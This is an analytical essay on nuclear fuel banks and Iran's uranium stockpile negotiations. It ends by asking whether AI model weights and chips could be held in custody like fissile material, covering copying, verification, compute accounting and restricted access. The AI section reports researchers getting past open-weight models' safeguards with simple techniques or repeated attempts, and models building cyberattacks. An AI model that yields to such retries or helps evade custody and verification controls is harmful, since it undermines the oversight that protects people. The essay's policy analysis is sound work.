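The argument for the bank, as Podvig (2008) summarises it in *The realities of nuclear fuel supply guarantees*, is that countries planning reactors may be willing to do without enrichment plants if they can count on fuel. Nuclear power could then spread without the technology for making bomb material. On this view, the bank can be working even though no country has requested fuel since 2019. The agency's memo described the bank as "designed to be used rarely", and a government can feel safer because a reserve exists even if it never buys any of the fuel. Defenders add that the bank makes it harder for a government to claim that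 it must enrich uranium in case suppliers cut it off. The National Interest's *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Fuel Bank* predicted in 2015 that the bank would have a "significant impact" on the spread of nuclear weapons.

Critics doubt that fear of a fuel cut-off was ever a major reason for states to enrich uranium. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the debate largely to the perceived risk that more countries would acquire the technology. Most nuclear capacity was already in countries with enrichment plants, and the experts of 2005 had found that the market could largely assure supply. According to a Century Foundation essay, the countries that had been refused fuel, including India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, were refused it because of their conduct on proliferation. The bank's safeguards conditions are meant to exclude states with such records. The essay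 also objects to guaranteeing fuel below market prices, but the bank charges buyers the cost of replacing the uranium.

Governments may want enrichment for reasons a reserve cannot address. The Hoover Institution lists energy security, keeping up with regional neighbours' technology, and the security benefits a state may see in being able to enrich. The bank addresses only the first, and only for small programmes. A country with twenty reactors could reasonably say that three reloads were not enough. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the bank was for countries "just starting out".

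The excuse argument has another weakness. To win votes, the bank's supporters affirmed every member's right to build enrichment plants, so a government that wants one can cite this right without claiming that it fears losing its fuel supply.

The record since 2010 does not show that the bank has deterred anyone. Around 2012, the Congressional Research Service found that South Korea was the only country without enrichment or reprocessing that was actively seeking either. The bank held no uranium for another seven years, so it cannot explain why so few countries were interested. Cost and export controls are better explanations. Since the 1970s, the main suppliers had informally refused to transfer these technologies outside their group, and no new state had obtained them by contract. The United Arab Emirates, one of the bank's donors, promised not to enrich in its 2009 cooperation agreement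 with the United States, before the Board approved the bank. American reactor technology and political support were probably worth more to it than a share in a small reserve.

Iran is the obvious counterexample, but it is a poor test of the bank's effect because it was enriching uranium long before the bank opened, and Russia's offer to enrich uranium for it on Russian soil had not persuaded it to stop. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) cites an IAEA figure of 128.3 kg of Iranian uranium at about 60% enrichment in October 2023, nearly four years after the bank was full. The bank's guaranteed supply of ordinary reactor fuel was no substitute for uranium enriched to that level.

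Critics can't rule out that the bank has had an effect, because a government that drops the idea of an enrichment plant may leave no public record of why. The bank costs its donors so little that influencing even one such decision would justify it. But no government is known to have credited the bank with such a decision, and supporters need at least one example before they can claim success.

PNNL, an American national laboratory, thought IAEA ownership might be a disadvantage because the agency would have to safeguard its own uranium. It preferred that the agency only inspect reserves and set the conditions for their release. This conflict of interest is manageable when the agency owns sixty sealed cylinders in one building, but it would be much more serious if the agency ran an enrichment plant.

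### What happened when buyers turned away from Russia

Before the bank opened, former US senator Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman, wrote that Ukraine could benefit from it if Russia cut off its fuel, according to NTI. Ukraine later turned to Westinghouse, an American company, instead. In September 2023 it loaded the company's fuel into one of its smaller Russian-designed reactors for the first time (Bellona 2023). That month it also sent its first batch of domestically mined uranium to Canada. NucNet reports that operators of Russian-designed reactors across Europe stepped up their search for other suppliers after Russia invaded Ukraine.

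Ukraine already owned 10% of an international enrichment centre at Angarsk, separate from the Russian reserve there. Russia founded the centre in 2007 to guarantee its partners access to enrichment. Kazakhstan and Armenia also held 10% each, and Rosatom kept the other 70%. A minority share in a plant on Russian soil was of little use to Ukraine once the two countries were at war. The Russian reserve has the same weakness, and would reassure a customer only in disputes with other suppliers.

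The fuel bank avoids this problem because the IAEA owns it, but it was not designed for what happened to the uranium trade after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Atoms for Sale* (Dolzikova, 2023) found that Rosatom kept exporting fuel for at least the first year of the war and that Western sanctions had not restricted the trade. Most customers who left did so by choice, but the bank is for countries that cannot obtain uranium anywhere else. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers available until 2028, and Russia restricted exports to the United States in return. The United States cannot buy from the bank, because it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

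Many of the operators also needed finished fuel. Ukraine struggled to find a company that could make fuel assemblies for Russian-designed reactors. Neither the IAEA bank nor the Russian reserve guarantees that service, as Trend had pointed out in 2010. In its 2006 proposal, the industry had rejected a reserve of finished fuel because it would have to stock a different design for each type of reactor, at substantial cost.

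These events support the critics' claim that the market can replace a lost supplier, though at a high price. Power Magazine reports that the prices of all three components of nuclear fuel roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, partly because buyers were avoiding Russia. The bank would not have protected its customers from the increase.

The market also needed help from governments. The EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) explains that investors hesitated to build new enrichment plants because cheaper Russian supply might return after the war and ruin them. It considered import bans as one way to protect these investors. In May 2025, the European Commission adopted a plan to end Russian energy imports. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) still warned of dependence on others for conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that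 enrichment plants use. World Nuclear News' *Calm approach the right strategy for energy security, says panel* reports that one speaker at a 2022 industry panel called the American reserve a "potential short-term backstop". Another wanted the industry to agree on how much fuel companies should keep in stock, because fuel banks are only for emergencies.

The bank's uranium is limited to 4.95% enrichment, so it cannot address a growing part of the supply problem. Some planned small reactors need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, and the OECD NEA's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2024) reports that commercial production in OECD countries is limited. The IAEA and Kazakhstan could agree to raise the bank's limit, but uranium enriched to just under 20% is so much closer to weapon grade that a reserve of it would need much stricter guarding and a more cautious rule for release.

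## Why did Iran send uranium abroad in 2015 and refuse in 2026?

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under an agreement that gave it natural uranium, sanctions relief and acceptance of a limited enrichment programme. In 2026 it refused to give up a smaller but more dangerous stock, which the IAEA last estimated at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By then the United States had left the 2015 agreement and, with Israel, had bombed Iran twice. Iran reportedly wanted a guarantee that it could get the uranium back, and no custodian acceptable to Washington could easily give one. Guarantees had already been a problem in 2009 and 2010, when a smaller exchange fell through.

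### The fuel swap of 2009 and 2010

The Tehran Research Reactor makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to about 20%. In 2009 it had about a year's fuel left, and only Argentina and France could make more. That October Iran agreed in principle to a plan by France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA, known as the Vienna Group. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* reports that under the plan Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium (LEU) to Russia in a single batch by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to 20%, and France would make it into fuel.

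Iran had about 1,600 kg of low-enriched uranium at the time, and 1,200 kg was roughly enough for one weapon if enriched further. The swap would have left Iran with too little for a weapon until it produced more.

Iran then asked for "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive. It proposed exchanging uranium for fuel either simultaneously on Iranian soil or in small batches. Either method would have protected Iran from giving up its uranium and receiving no fuel, but most of the uranium would have stayed in the country while France made the fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that Turkey hold the uranium in escrow until the fuel was ready.

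Iran accepted this in May 2010, after mediation by Brazil and Turkey. The terms are in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010):

- Iran would deposit the 1,200 kg in Turkey within a month and continue to own it.
- Iran and the IAEA could send observers to watch over it.
- The Vienna Group would deliver 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year.
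- If the declaration's terms were broken, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

The declaration did not say who would decide whether someone had broken the terms, so Iran could have declared a breach and asked for its uranium back, and Turkey would have had no agreed grounds for refusing. This was a weak form of custody, but the material was only low-enriched uranium (LEU).

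The escrow, which President Barack Obama had recommended in a letter to Brazil's president that April, settled who had to go first. But by May Iran had 2,000 to 2,400 kg of LEU, by a French estimate, so the same 1,200 kg deposit would have left it with 800 to 1,200 kg, possibly enough for a weapon. At the rate its stock had grown since October, Iran could have replaced the deposit in one to two years. It had also begun enriching uranium to 20% in February. An Iranian official had said this would stop if foreigners supplied the fuel, but on the day of the declaration he said it would continue.

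Secretary of State Hillary Clinton objected that the deal was "buying time for Iran", as the Elcano Royal Institute (2010) records. She thought Iran had agreed only because new UN sanctions were close. The five permanent members of the Security Council circulated a draft sanctions resolution the next day. Brazil's foreign minister complained that nobody had told his government that continued enrichment to 20% would rule out a deal, but American officials disputed his account. Iran still formally notified the IAEA of the agreement, though its politicians hinted at pulling out if sanctions followed, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian uranium agreement submitted to IAEA*. The Council imposed sanctions in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and the swap never took place.

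Iran's demand for guarantees delayed the exchange, but its enrichment plants did more to end it, because a country that sends its uranium abroad reassures others much less if it can keep enriching more.

### What Iran received in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal limited Iran's enrichment plants as well as its uranium stockpile. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. It had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. It also had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, but could continue enriching with around 5,000.

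Iran chose to ship most of the excess. It sent about 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia, according to Marabayeva's *Kazakhstan open to hosting Iran's uranium stockpile if nuclear deal is reached*. As part of the arrangement, Kazakhstan's state uranium company supplied Iran with 60 tonnes of natural uranium, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026). Those 60 tonnes contained about 420 kg of uranium-235. If the LEU was enriched to about 3.5%, Iran's usual level at the time, the 11 tonnes contained about 385 kg. So Iran got back at least as much uranium-235 as it gave up, but lost the work it had put into enriching it.

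The order of steps is probably the best explanation for why Iran completed the exchange. The main sanctions were to end only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had cut its uranium stock and removed the centrifuges, so Iran had to take the first risk. But the reward was large and the risk was brief. Iran sent the uranium abroad at the end of December 2015, and the sanctions ended less than three weeks later.

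The exchange also avoided the arguments over custody. Iran sold the uranium, so nobody had to agree on when Russia should return it. If the agreement collapsed, Iran could build a new stock with its own natural uranium and centrifuges, which was a better guarantee than any Russian promise to return the old one.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. Iran lost the sanctions relief it had been promised but was able to replace the uranium it had sent abroad with material much closer to weapon grade.

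### A stock of more than ten significant quantities

The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States soon joined the attacks. Since then the agency has been unable to establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In March 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the remaining uranium was mainly in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which the agency believed held slightly more than 200 kg.

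At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium, so the stock amounted to about 10.6 of them. It weighed only 4% as much as the LEU sent to Russia in 2015, which amounted to about five significant quantities by the IAEA's measure for LEU.

Iran would also need to do little further enrichment. Enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 60% leaves about 12, and reaching 90% requires removing only about four more. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, which would delay Iran more than the remaining enrichment would.

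The uncertainty would make custody harder even if Iran agreed to it. Suppose Iran dug out its containers and handed over 400 kg. The missing 41 kg, almost a full significant quantity, might be lost in a collapsed tunnel or hidden somewhere else. The custodian could not learn which by guarding the 400 kg, so inspectors would have to examine the bombed sites as well as the delivery.

Iran says it needs some highly enriched uranium for medical purposes and for the Tehran reactor. Those uses can account for only a small part of the stock. Diluting 440.9 kg with natural uranium to just under 20% enrichment would yield about 1.4 tonnes, more than ten times the fuel Iran was to receive for the reactor in 2010.

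### Kazakhstan's offer

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and the uranium became one of the main subjects of the talks that followed. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan met Grossi in Astana on 26 May. Three days later, Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan was willing to take the uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal. The Kazakh foreign ministry confirmed this but called it technical assistance that depended on an agreement among all the parties.

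Kazakhstan is on good terms with all the main governments involved, and it had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Miras Zhiyenbayev, an adviser at a university in Astana, proposed holding Iran's uranium in escrow in Kazakhstan under IAEA supervision. *Will US take up Kazakhstan’s offer to host Iran’s uranium stockpile?* (Khodjayev, 2026) summarises the proposal as a way for Iran to say it had placed the uranium under international supervision and had not surrendered it to a rival.

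Grossi pointed to the agency's fuel bank at the Ulba plant and said "we have a place where this could be stored safely". The site was less ready than this suggested, because the bank is full and is allowed to hold only LEU. The Times of Central Asia concludes that Iran's uranium would need new legal documents, money, custody rules and probably a separate building. This is partly because a full-sized fuel bank cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% could start an accidental chain reaction, so HEU has to go into much smaller containers kept well apart. HEU also needs stronger guarding.

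Iran could dilute the uranium before sending it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggests diluting it to less than 5% in Iran under IAEA supervision, then shipping it to the fuel bank, selling it or storing it above ground. Diluting the whole stock with natural uranium to the bank's limit of 4.95% would produce about 6.2 tonnes, enough to fill four or five of the bank's cylinders. The IAEA and Kazakhstan would still have to raise the limit on cylinders, but that would probably be easier than building and guarding a store for HEU.

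### Who could promise to give it back?

Earlier in May, Iran had reportedly offered to dilute some of its uranium and send the rest to a third country. It wanted guarantees that the exported uranium would be returned if the talks failed or Washington later quit the agreement, according to ARY News' *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Trump called Iran's response "totally unacceptable". Free Malaysia Today's *What we know about Iran’s response to US peace proposal* (2026) reports that Iran's Tasnim news agency disputed the Journal's account, particularly on the uranium. The demand for guarantees would make sense after the US quit the 2015 deal in 2018, but the evidence that Iran made it is second-hand.

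Suppose Kazakhstan accepts 400 kg of uranium on those terms, and two years later an American president restores sanctions on Iran. Iran asks for its uranium back. Both countries have a Caspian coast, so a ship could carry it without crossing another country's territory. But Kazakhstan would be delivering more than nine significant quantities to a government in an open dispute with the United States. Washington would threaten Kazakhstan with sanctions, and American or Israeli aircraft might attack the shipment. Iran has to consider now whether Kazakhstan would return the uranium despite those risks.

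The United States faces the opposite problem. If the guarantee of return works, Iran recovers its uranium just when relations have broken down and the risk of a weapon is highest. A more reliable guarantee therefore makes the transfer less protective for everyone else. The experts who designed International Plutonium Storage faced a milder version of this conflict in 1982, when they could not agree on whether the IAEA could refuse to return a deposit.

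Rozanskij (2026), in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium*, judges that only Russia and China could guarantee the uranium's return. They could resist American pressure better than Kazakhstan, but it is less clear that they would want to hand the uranium over, since either might prefer to keep it as leverage over both sides. President Vladimir Putin offered to store it, according to DW, but Trump had ruled out both countries as custodians. Trump wanted the uranium destroyed on site, handed to the United States or moved to another acceptable location.

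A UN resolution would offer Iran only limited reassurance. The Security Council endorsed the 2015 agreement, and the United States left it anyway. A new resolution could give Iran a legal right to its deposit, but Iran would still depend on Kazakhstan to deliver it.

Moving the uranium in stages would reduce the risk for Iran. It could send four batches of 110 kg and receive part of the sanctions relief after each. The American purchase of Russian HEU worked similarly, with Russia paid for each shipment. But Russia had hundreds of tonnes left, and the United States was not trying to leave it with too little for a bomb. After three batches, Iran would still have enough for two weapons by the IAEA's measure, so the last batch would matter most.

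Destroying the stock in Iran avoids the question of its return. Andrea Stricker, a non-proliferation analyst, preferred this option for that reason in Fox News' *What it would take to destroy or remove Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Diluting it would have much the same effect, though Iran could reverse this if it had a working enrichment plant.

### The June memorandum and the November refusal

*Iran's Supreme Leader says enriched uranium must stay in country* (Hafezi and Ayyub, 21 May 2026) reported that Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered that the uranium not go abroad. Two senior Iranian sources said officials feared that sending it away would leave the country more exposed to attack. One source said that diluting it under IAEA supervision was still possible.

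For a few weeks this looked like the basis of a compromise. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum requiring, at a minimum, that the stock be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. According to the transcript in Axios' *READ* (2026), the memorandum also committed the United States to end sanctions on an agreed schedule and to draw up a plan of at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Negotiators had 60 days to agree on the details and could extend the deadline.

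The ceasefire broke down two weeks later. The two sides also still seemed to disagree about the diluted uranium, which Trump apparently wanted shipped out and Iran wanted to keep, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In July an American official said there would be no deal "if we don't get the dust", meaning the uranium, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover*.

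In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

Iran's public position had hardened by November. On 9 November its foreign ministry ruled out a transfer, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda* (2026). Two days later Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) also quotes him denying that talks with Washington were under way. Tserkovny reports that he said Iran would use the uranium for planned nuclear-powered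 ships and submarines. Iran has no such vessels, so it does not yet need the uranium for that purpose.

On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that by 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran let inspectors back in.

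### Which change mattered most?

| | 2009–2010 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,200 kg of LEU | About 11 t of LEU | 440.9 kg at 60%, if all of it survived |
| Proposed holder | Turkey | Russia, as buyer | Never agreed |
| Right of return | At Iran's request, after a breach | None; Iran received natural uranium | Reportedly demanded by Iran |
| Main reward | Fuel for one research reactor | Sanctions relief and accepted enrichment | An end to the war, sanctions relief and reconstruction money |
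| Could Iran replace the stock? | Yes, in one to two years | Yes, but slowly under the agreed limits | Only with a working enrichment plant |

The American withdrawal in 2018 gave Iran good reason to distrust another exchange, but it cannot by itself explain the refusal. Hafezi and Ayyub report that after the withdrawal, but before the 2026 war, Iran had signalled it might ship out half of its 60%-enriched uranium. Their sources say the position changed because Trump repeatedly threatened to attack. The timing therefore suggests that the threat of war mattered more than the broken agreement.

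War also made the stock harder to replace. Iran rebuilt its stock after 2018, but the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, so it could no longer count on doing that again. Unless the plant at Isfahan works, the 60% uranium is most of what Iran has left to bargain with. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, whom Rozanskij quotes, expects Iran to prefer diluting part of the uranium at home to keep some leverage over Washington.

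Giving up the uranium would not necessarily make Iran safe either. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has said that he will not consider the war over until Iran also stops supporting allied militias and loses its ballistic missiles. But keeping the uranium is dangerous too, because it is one of the reasons Israel and the United States give for attacking.

A larger reward would probably not have persuaded Iran to send its uranium abroad. The memorandum of June 2026 offered far more than the reactor fuel of 2010 and, on paper, more than the agreement of 2015. But a government can restore sanctions or resume bombing after it has received the uranium, and Iran had experienced both. The refusal may still be partly a bargaining position, since Iranian officials had discussed dilution and perhaps even a transfer only six months earlier. To find out, Washington would have to offer something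 it could not easily take back once the uranium was gone.

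## Can AI model weights be held in custody as fissile material can?

AI model weights can only partly be held in custody as fissile material can. A custodian can guard a copy of a model's weights, but it cannot show that nobody else has one. Rivals also catch up quickly. In December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one. Weights have an advantage over uranium in that a custodian can run the model and hand out only its answers. The chips that train and run models resemble fissile material more closely than the weights do, but most methods for checking what chips are doing are unfinished.

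### What a custodian would hold

Training an AI model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights are an ordinary computer file. Anyone with the file, a fairly short program to run it and enough chips can use the model or train it further.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names the IAEA fuel bank and the proposed Atomic Development Authority as precedents for a body that holds dangerous technology. Critics reply that AI is digital and hard to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison can still be useful despite such differences, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Whether custody would fail for model weights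 depends on which property of nuclear material it relies on.

### Copying and deletion

Kazakhstan no longer had the uranium that was flown to Tennessee in 1994, but a company that delivers its model weights to a custodian still has them unless it erases all its own copies.

Copying is also fast. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transmit it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, it would cross the same link in about 37 minutes.

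Inspectors could watch a company shred the disks that hold its weights, but they could not confirm that nobody had copied the weights earlier. This problem would be milder for a custodian of Iran's uranium, because hidden uranium does not multiply, whereas a single forgotten backup can restore any number of copies.

Research on verification has not solved this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to establish which program a chip is running and where its model and data are, when the operator may be trying to disguise them. A solution would help with the chips that inspectors monitor, but it would not reveal copies of the weights stored on disks elsewhere.

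Custody is therefore more plausible if it begins before any copies have spread. A custodian could control the data centre where a model is trained and never let the weights out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call a similar arrangement promising for monitoring how a model is used. Strong security would keep the weights inside one data centre, and inspectors would watch it closely. They also list protecting weights against theft among the measures that need an early start.

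A slow connection to the outside world would help protect the weights. If a data centre could send out at most one megabyte per second, which is still well over 100,000 words of English text each second, a thief would need more than eleven days to extract one terabyte over the network. That would give guards time to notice the theft, but it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

Custody is pointless if the developer has already published the weights, because the developer cannot undo the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of leading models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that after a release anyone can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

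### Accounting for files

A material balance would not reveal the theft of model weights. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the closing stock equals the opening stock however many times the weights have been stolen.

Computers can at least check a file's identity. A standard calculation turns the file into a short "fingerprint", which changes if even one number in the file changes. An inspector could use this to confirm that a sealed copy had not changed since it was deposited. But a thief could slightly alter a few weights in a stolen copy, which would give it a new fingerprint, and it would work just as well.

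The depositor might also hand over the wrong model, such as an older and weaker one. To rule this out, the custodian would have to show that the deposited weights match those the company uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this with protected areas inside some AI chips. These areas run only code that both parties have approved and hide the data from both of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government.

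Nor do weights emit radiation, as plutonium does, so no detector could find a model on a hard drive from outside the building.

### How long would custody keep its value?

Highly enriched uranium from the 1960s can still be used in weapons, and a state that gives it up needs an enrichment plant to replace it. Model weights lose their exclusivity much sooner, because rivals train their own models with the same capabilities.

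The best public evidence on how soon other developers can match a leading model comes from comparing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of benchmarks and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

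Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, gives averages of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber abilities, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind.

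The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate the lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For custody, the lag should be counted from when a dangerous model first exists, which may be months before its release.

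One case has already tested how long restriction lasts. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Two months later Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. That conclusion was premature, because the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview.

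By September it was much closer to the truth. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying Zhipu's release as reckless, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 may still be slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. Either way, the restriction stayed useful for about five months. In that time, the organisations with access used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

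Five months was useful to people repairing software, but it is very short for diplomacy. The host state agreement for the fuel bank alone took more than three years. A treaty covering one named model would probably be obsolete before anyone signed it, so a custody agreement would have to cover any model that reaches a certain level of ability, including future models.

These lags reflect the fact that several capable companies choose to publish their weights. If every such company joined a custody scheme, no downloadable equivalent would appear three months later, and the scheme would last until outsiders could afford to train their own. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four.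 Universal custody could therefore delay outsiders by years, rather than the months gained by holding one company's model, but it would need the agreement of the governments and companies least willing to fall behind. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so an American scheme without China would not work for long.

### Using a model without releasing it

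Nuclear fuel has to leave storage before a reactor can burn it, and the custodian then loses direct control of it. A custodian of model weights can instead keep the file, run the model on its own chips and send out only the answers. It can refuse a request or cut off a user at once without recovering anything.

Companies with closed models already work this way. They monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. Fasano and colleagues got around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after a few more tries.

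However, a custodian that also runs the models has a much bigger job. The IAEA only has to look after the cylinders in its fuel bank, but a custodian of weights would need a data centre large enough for all its users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot ran out of computing capacity for its own model, Kimi K3, and so stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling it.

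The custodian would also see its users' requests. A government might accept that for translating documents but not for military planning or for work on its own AI. It could insist on hiding its requests, but the custodian could not then check whether they were dangerous.

Through distillation, a rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Nuclear custody has no equivalent problem, because nobody can reconstruct a reactor's fuel from the electricity it sells. A custodian can limit how many questions each user asks and look for suspicious patterns, but any service that is useful to many people also gives imitators something to learn from.

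Distillation also complicates the evidence on lags. If some open-weight developers caught up partly by copying the answers of closed models, they would take longer to match a model they could not query. A custodian could gain time by restricting access to a few trusted users, but this would deny the benefits to everyone else.

### Are chips the closer counterpart?

Many proposals for governing AI focus on chips instead of weights. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues (2024) and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) as examples of work that treats the supply of advanced chips much as nuclear policy treats fissile material. The argument is that training a leading model takes thousands of chips, that few companies can make them, and that chips are physical objects, so someone who hands one over no longer has it.

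| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sender lose what it delivers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, with some measurement error | No | Yes, one by one |
| What does a replacement require? | An enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Chips, data and skilled staff | Advanced chip factories |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No | No |
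| Can someone use it from a distance? | No | Yes, through its answers | Yes, by renting time on it |
| How much is dangerous? | A few kilograms, fixed by physics | One copy | An amount that shrinks as training improves |

Moonshot's chip shortage in July 2026 supports the argument, since the company had some of the best weights in the world and too few chips to serve its customers. But Moonshot dealt with the shortage by publishing the weights, which let other organisations run Kimi K3 on their own chips. Controlling one company's chips would therefore not have contained the model.

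The comparison between chips and uranium is also slightly inaccurate, because chips are not used up. The same chips can train one model after another, which makes them more like centrifuges. A state can put diverted uranium into a weapon only once, but it can use 10,000 diverted chips to keep producing models for years.

A more serious limit is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Six chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, with some memory left for computation. That is enough to run one copy, which may be enough to do harm. Epoch AI's list includes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. It also includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware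 match the leading models from a year or less before. Control of chips can therefore limit who trains a powerful model and who runs millions of copies, but it offers little protection once the weights are out of custody.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors need to know where chips are before they can control them. Scher and Thiergart recommend following the chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count chips in person and install cameras, which requires access but no new technology. Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

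It is harder to confirm what the chips are computing. One method, compute accounting, resembles a material balance. The operator records every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check whether the results match, and any chip time not explained by confirmed jobs is treated as unaccounted for.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 60 days of its activity. The chips could have run for a total of 14.4 million chip-hours. Confirmed jobs account for 14 million, which leaves 400,000. A forbidden training run that needs 5,000 chips for the whole period would take 7.2 million chip-hours, so nobody could have hidden it there.

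However, eighteen such centres could have hidden it together if each contributed its unexplained time and they exchanged data fast enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing this by limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text but not to coordinate a training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

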